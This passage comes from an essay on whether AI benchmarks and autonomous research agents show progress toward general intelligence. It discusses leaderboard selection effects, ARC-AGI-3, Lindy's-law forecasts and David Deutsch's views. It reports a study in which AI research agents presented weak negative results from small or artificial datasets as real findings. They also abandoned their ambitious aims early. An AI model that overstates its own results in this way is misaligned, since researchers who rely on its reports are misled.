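Chatbot Arena, where people compare two anonymous answers and choose the better one, has a different problem. Some companies privately tried many versions of a model and published only the best result. This is the same kind of selection as searching ten historical projects for one success. It also illustrates Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

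Landgrebe and Smith say that the flaws weaken the case for general intelligence in machines but do not show that it is impossible. They predict that machines will fail on continually renewed tests that developers cannot see in advance or optimise for, because machines cannot cope with sequences absent from their training data.

ARC-AGI-3 meets part of that description, since ARC Prize keeps the scored games private, and Astra did well on them. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that the games have stable rules, whereas the world keeps changing. That is a real difference, but it makes the barrier narrower than an inability to handle anything new. Researchers could test this narrower barrier by changing a game's rules during play and comparing how well the agent and a person recover.

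### Research without a fixed score

Most of these tests have answers that a computer can check, so Deutsch could say that a system might do well on all of them without being any closer to creating new explanations. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports a test closer to what he has in mind.

In one test, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were not yet public, so the agent could not look up their findings. It had up to six days for each question, with web access, $3,000 to spend on the model, and additional computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers then reviewed what it produced.

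The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors firmly rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. The agents had tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and then presented weak negative results as real findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues also describe where the agents went wrong, which helps in judging Deutsch's view that knowledge comes from guessing and criticism. The agents could apparently make reasonable guesses, since they proposed ideas much like those of the human authors. They could also get good criticism, because AI reviewers identified many of the faults that the authors later found. But in these two cases the agents were weakest at using criticism to replace a bad guess, and usually added a caveat instead of trying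 a better idea.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. GPT-5.6 Sol made nearly all the same mistakes on one of the questions, so the problem is less likely to be peculiar to one model or its software. Kirgis and his co-authors take the results as evidence about today's agents and plan to try newer models. A single round of failures is not enough to tell a lasting barrier from an ability that is still developing.

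Acceptance through ordinary peer review can overstate what AI systems can do. An AI workshop has accepted work written by an AI system, and a language conference has accepted work that an AI system wrote with some human help. But conference decisions are inconsistent. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would be rejected if they were reviewed again. If reviewers accept 5% of poor papers, someone who submits 20 poor papers has a 64% chance of getting at least one accepted.

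### A better aircraft or a rocket

The systems that passed these tests differed from earlier ones in more than size. Developers had trained them to reason through reinforcement learning, which means letting a model attempt problems and strengthening whatever led to correct answers. They had also given models tools, such as the ability to run code, and built agents that let them work for hours. A critic could argue that these were new principles, so the improvements support the view that scaling up earlier systems would never have been enough.

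The history of ARC-AGI-1 fits this argument quite well. Over four years, mostly making models bigger and better trained raised scores by about five percentage points, and reasoning then added about seventy. But the reasoning models were still transformers that had first learned to predict text, and reinforcement learning is decades old. The two settings that tripled Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 did not change the model.

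The jet engine may be a better comparison than either the aircraft or the rocket. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* describes the history of the airspeed record as three or four generations of technology, including propellers, turbojets and ramjets. Each improved until it reached its limit, and then a better one replaced it. A jet engine works on a different principle from a propeller, but it still needs air and usually a wing. Reasoning may likewise be a new principle that extends what the existing design can do without removing that design's ultimate limits, if it has any.

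To show that reasoning is more like a rocket, a critic would need a task on which the older method makes no progress at any scale, as a wing gets no lift in space. GPT-4o's score of 5% was low but not zero, and nobody trained a vastly larger model without reasoning to see whether it would score higher.

The answer also depends on what was predicted. Marcus, in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, writes that he always said scaling would not lead to AGI, "and it hasn't". If he means scaling with no other changes, recent progress is consistent with his view. But the incremental claim also allows for other improvements in methods, so it could be true even if scaling alone fails. The absence of AGI so far is also weak evidence against the incremental claim, because even an approach that eventually succeeds would go through a period without AGI.

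Marcus also reads too much into Altman's remark. Altman, who runs OpenAI, said he would bet that there is another architecture to find, as big an improvement as transformers were over the previous kind of network. He could expect that without believing that AGI requires a new architecture.

Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* grants the critics their main premise and asks how much difference it makes. Suppose AGI does need a discovery as important as the transformer, which appeared nine years before. Alexander uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted for *T* years will probably last about *T* more. In the form that matches his figures, the chance of a comparable discovery within *t* years is

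*t* / (*T* + *t*)

With *T* = 9, the chance reaches 25% after three years and 50% after nine. For a discovery as important as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the chance reaches 25% after about five years. So even someone who thinks language models are a dead end should take the possibility of AGI around 2030 seriously.

A reader of Astral Codex Ten complained that this is statistics with a single data point. Another pointed out that Lindy's law makes sense when you know nothing else, whereas we know the dates of several earlier discoveries. Those dates, which Alexander lists himself, show how much his estimate depends on choosing the right one:

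| If the missing discovery is as important as | Years since, in 2026 | Chance within five years |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning (2024) | 2 | 71% |
| The transformer (2017) | 9 | 36% |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 24% |
| The multi-layer network (1967) | 59 | 8% |

Alexander uses only the two middle rows, because critics such as LeCun and Marcus usually say that AI went wrong with language models. Deutsch, who thinks the missing idea is philosophical, might put it below the last row. The formula cannot show who is right, because they disagree about what is missing.

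Alexander also argues that new methods have tended to let scaling continue after an old method reached its limit. He expects that if language models stall, companies will try the alternatives they already have, and progress will resume from the same point. This argument has some force, because the computers and much of the data would still be available. But his own example of airspeed shows that a succession of methods can end. By his account, the last technology reached its limit at about 3,500 kilometres per hour, and nobody had enough reason to develop a better one. AI companies, though, have a much stronger incentive to continue.

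Some of his readers thought the missing ability was continual learning. Developers normally fix a model's connections before releasing it, so it does not keep learning from its work as a new employee does. One reader cited Steven Byrnes's argument that developers cannot turn a system that learned by imitation into a continual learner, and would have to train it differently from the start. Another suspected that the obstacle was mainly practical, since companies replace their models every few months anyway. Researchers could settle much of this disagreement by giving a language model modified to keep learning an unfamiliar job for a year and checking whether it improves as much as a person would.

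### Deutsch's answer to Altman

The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* reports David Deutsch's view that you cannot test for general intelligence as you would test software. He says we know that people have it from their stories, above all from how they choose what matters to them, and that a program that turns prompts into output has made no such choice.

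Altman asked Deutsch to suppose that a future GPT-8 had solved quantum gravity, the problem of reconciling quantum theory with Einstein's theory of gravity, and could explain why it had picked that problem and how it had solved it. Deutsch said that this would convince him.

His answer makes his position easier to test than it first appears. GPT-8 would produce both the solution and the explanation, so he accepts behaviour as evidence, as long as it includes a history and not just a score. If developers had trained GPT-8 to meet objectives they chose in advance, its success would refute his claim that such training cannot lead to AGI. It would help if developers recorded how they trained each system before anyone saw what it could do. Otherwise a critic could decide afterwards that any successful method must have contained a new principle.

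However, quantum gravity is a very demanding standard. Physicists have worked on it for about a century without success, and Deutsch considers all of them general intelligences, so an AI system's failure to solve it would be almost no evidence that the system lacks general intelligence. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* helps to explain why success would be so impressive. It argues that current AI predicts well within an existing framework, while major advances replace the framework, as Maxwell did when he reduced a patchwork of laws about electricity and magnetism to four equations. His equations also implied the existence of radio waves, which nobody had yet detected.

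Mathematics provides a less extreme case. Alexander says that an internal OpenAI model recently solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. If the proof holds up, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI can only recombine what people already know. But mathematicians had posed the problem and defined what would count as a solution, so Deutsch could say that the model never had to choose its own problem.

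A fairer test of his view would use smaller problems that nobody had set. An AI system would have to notice something puzzling, propose an explanation, abandon it if criticism showed it was wrong, and end up with one that specialists found new and correct. Researchers would need the full record of its work, not just its own account afterwards, because language models, like people, can give plausible reasons that had nothing to do with what they did.

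Kirgis and colleagues released a record of this sort for one of their two papers, and for now it favours Deutsch's claim. If later agents responded to criticism by finding better explanations, on problems they had chosen themselves, Deutsch would have to give up the claim or say what the agents still lacked.
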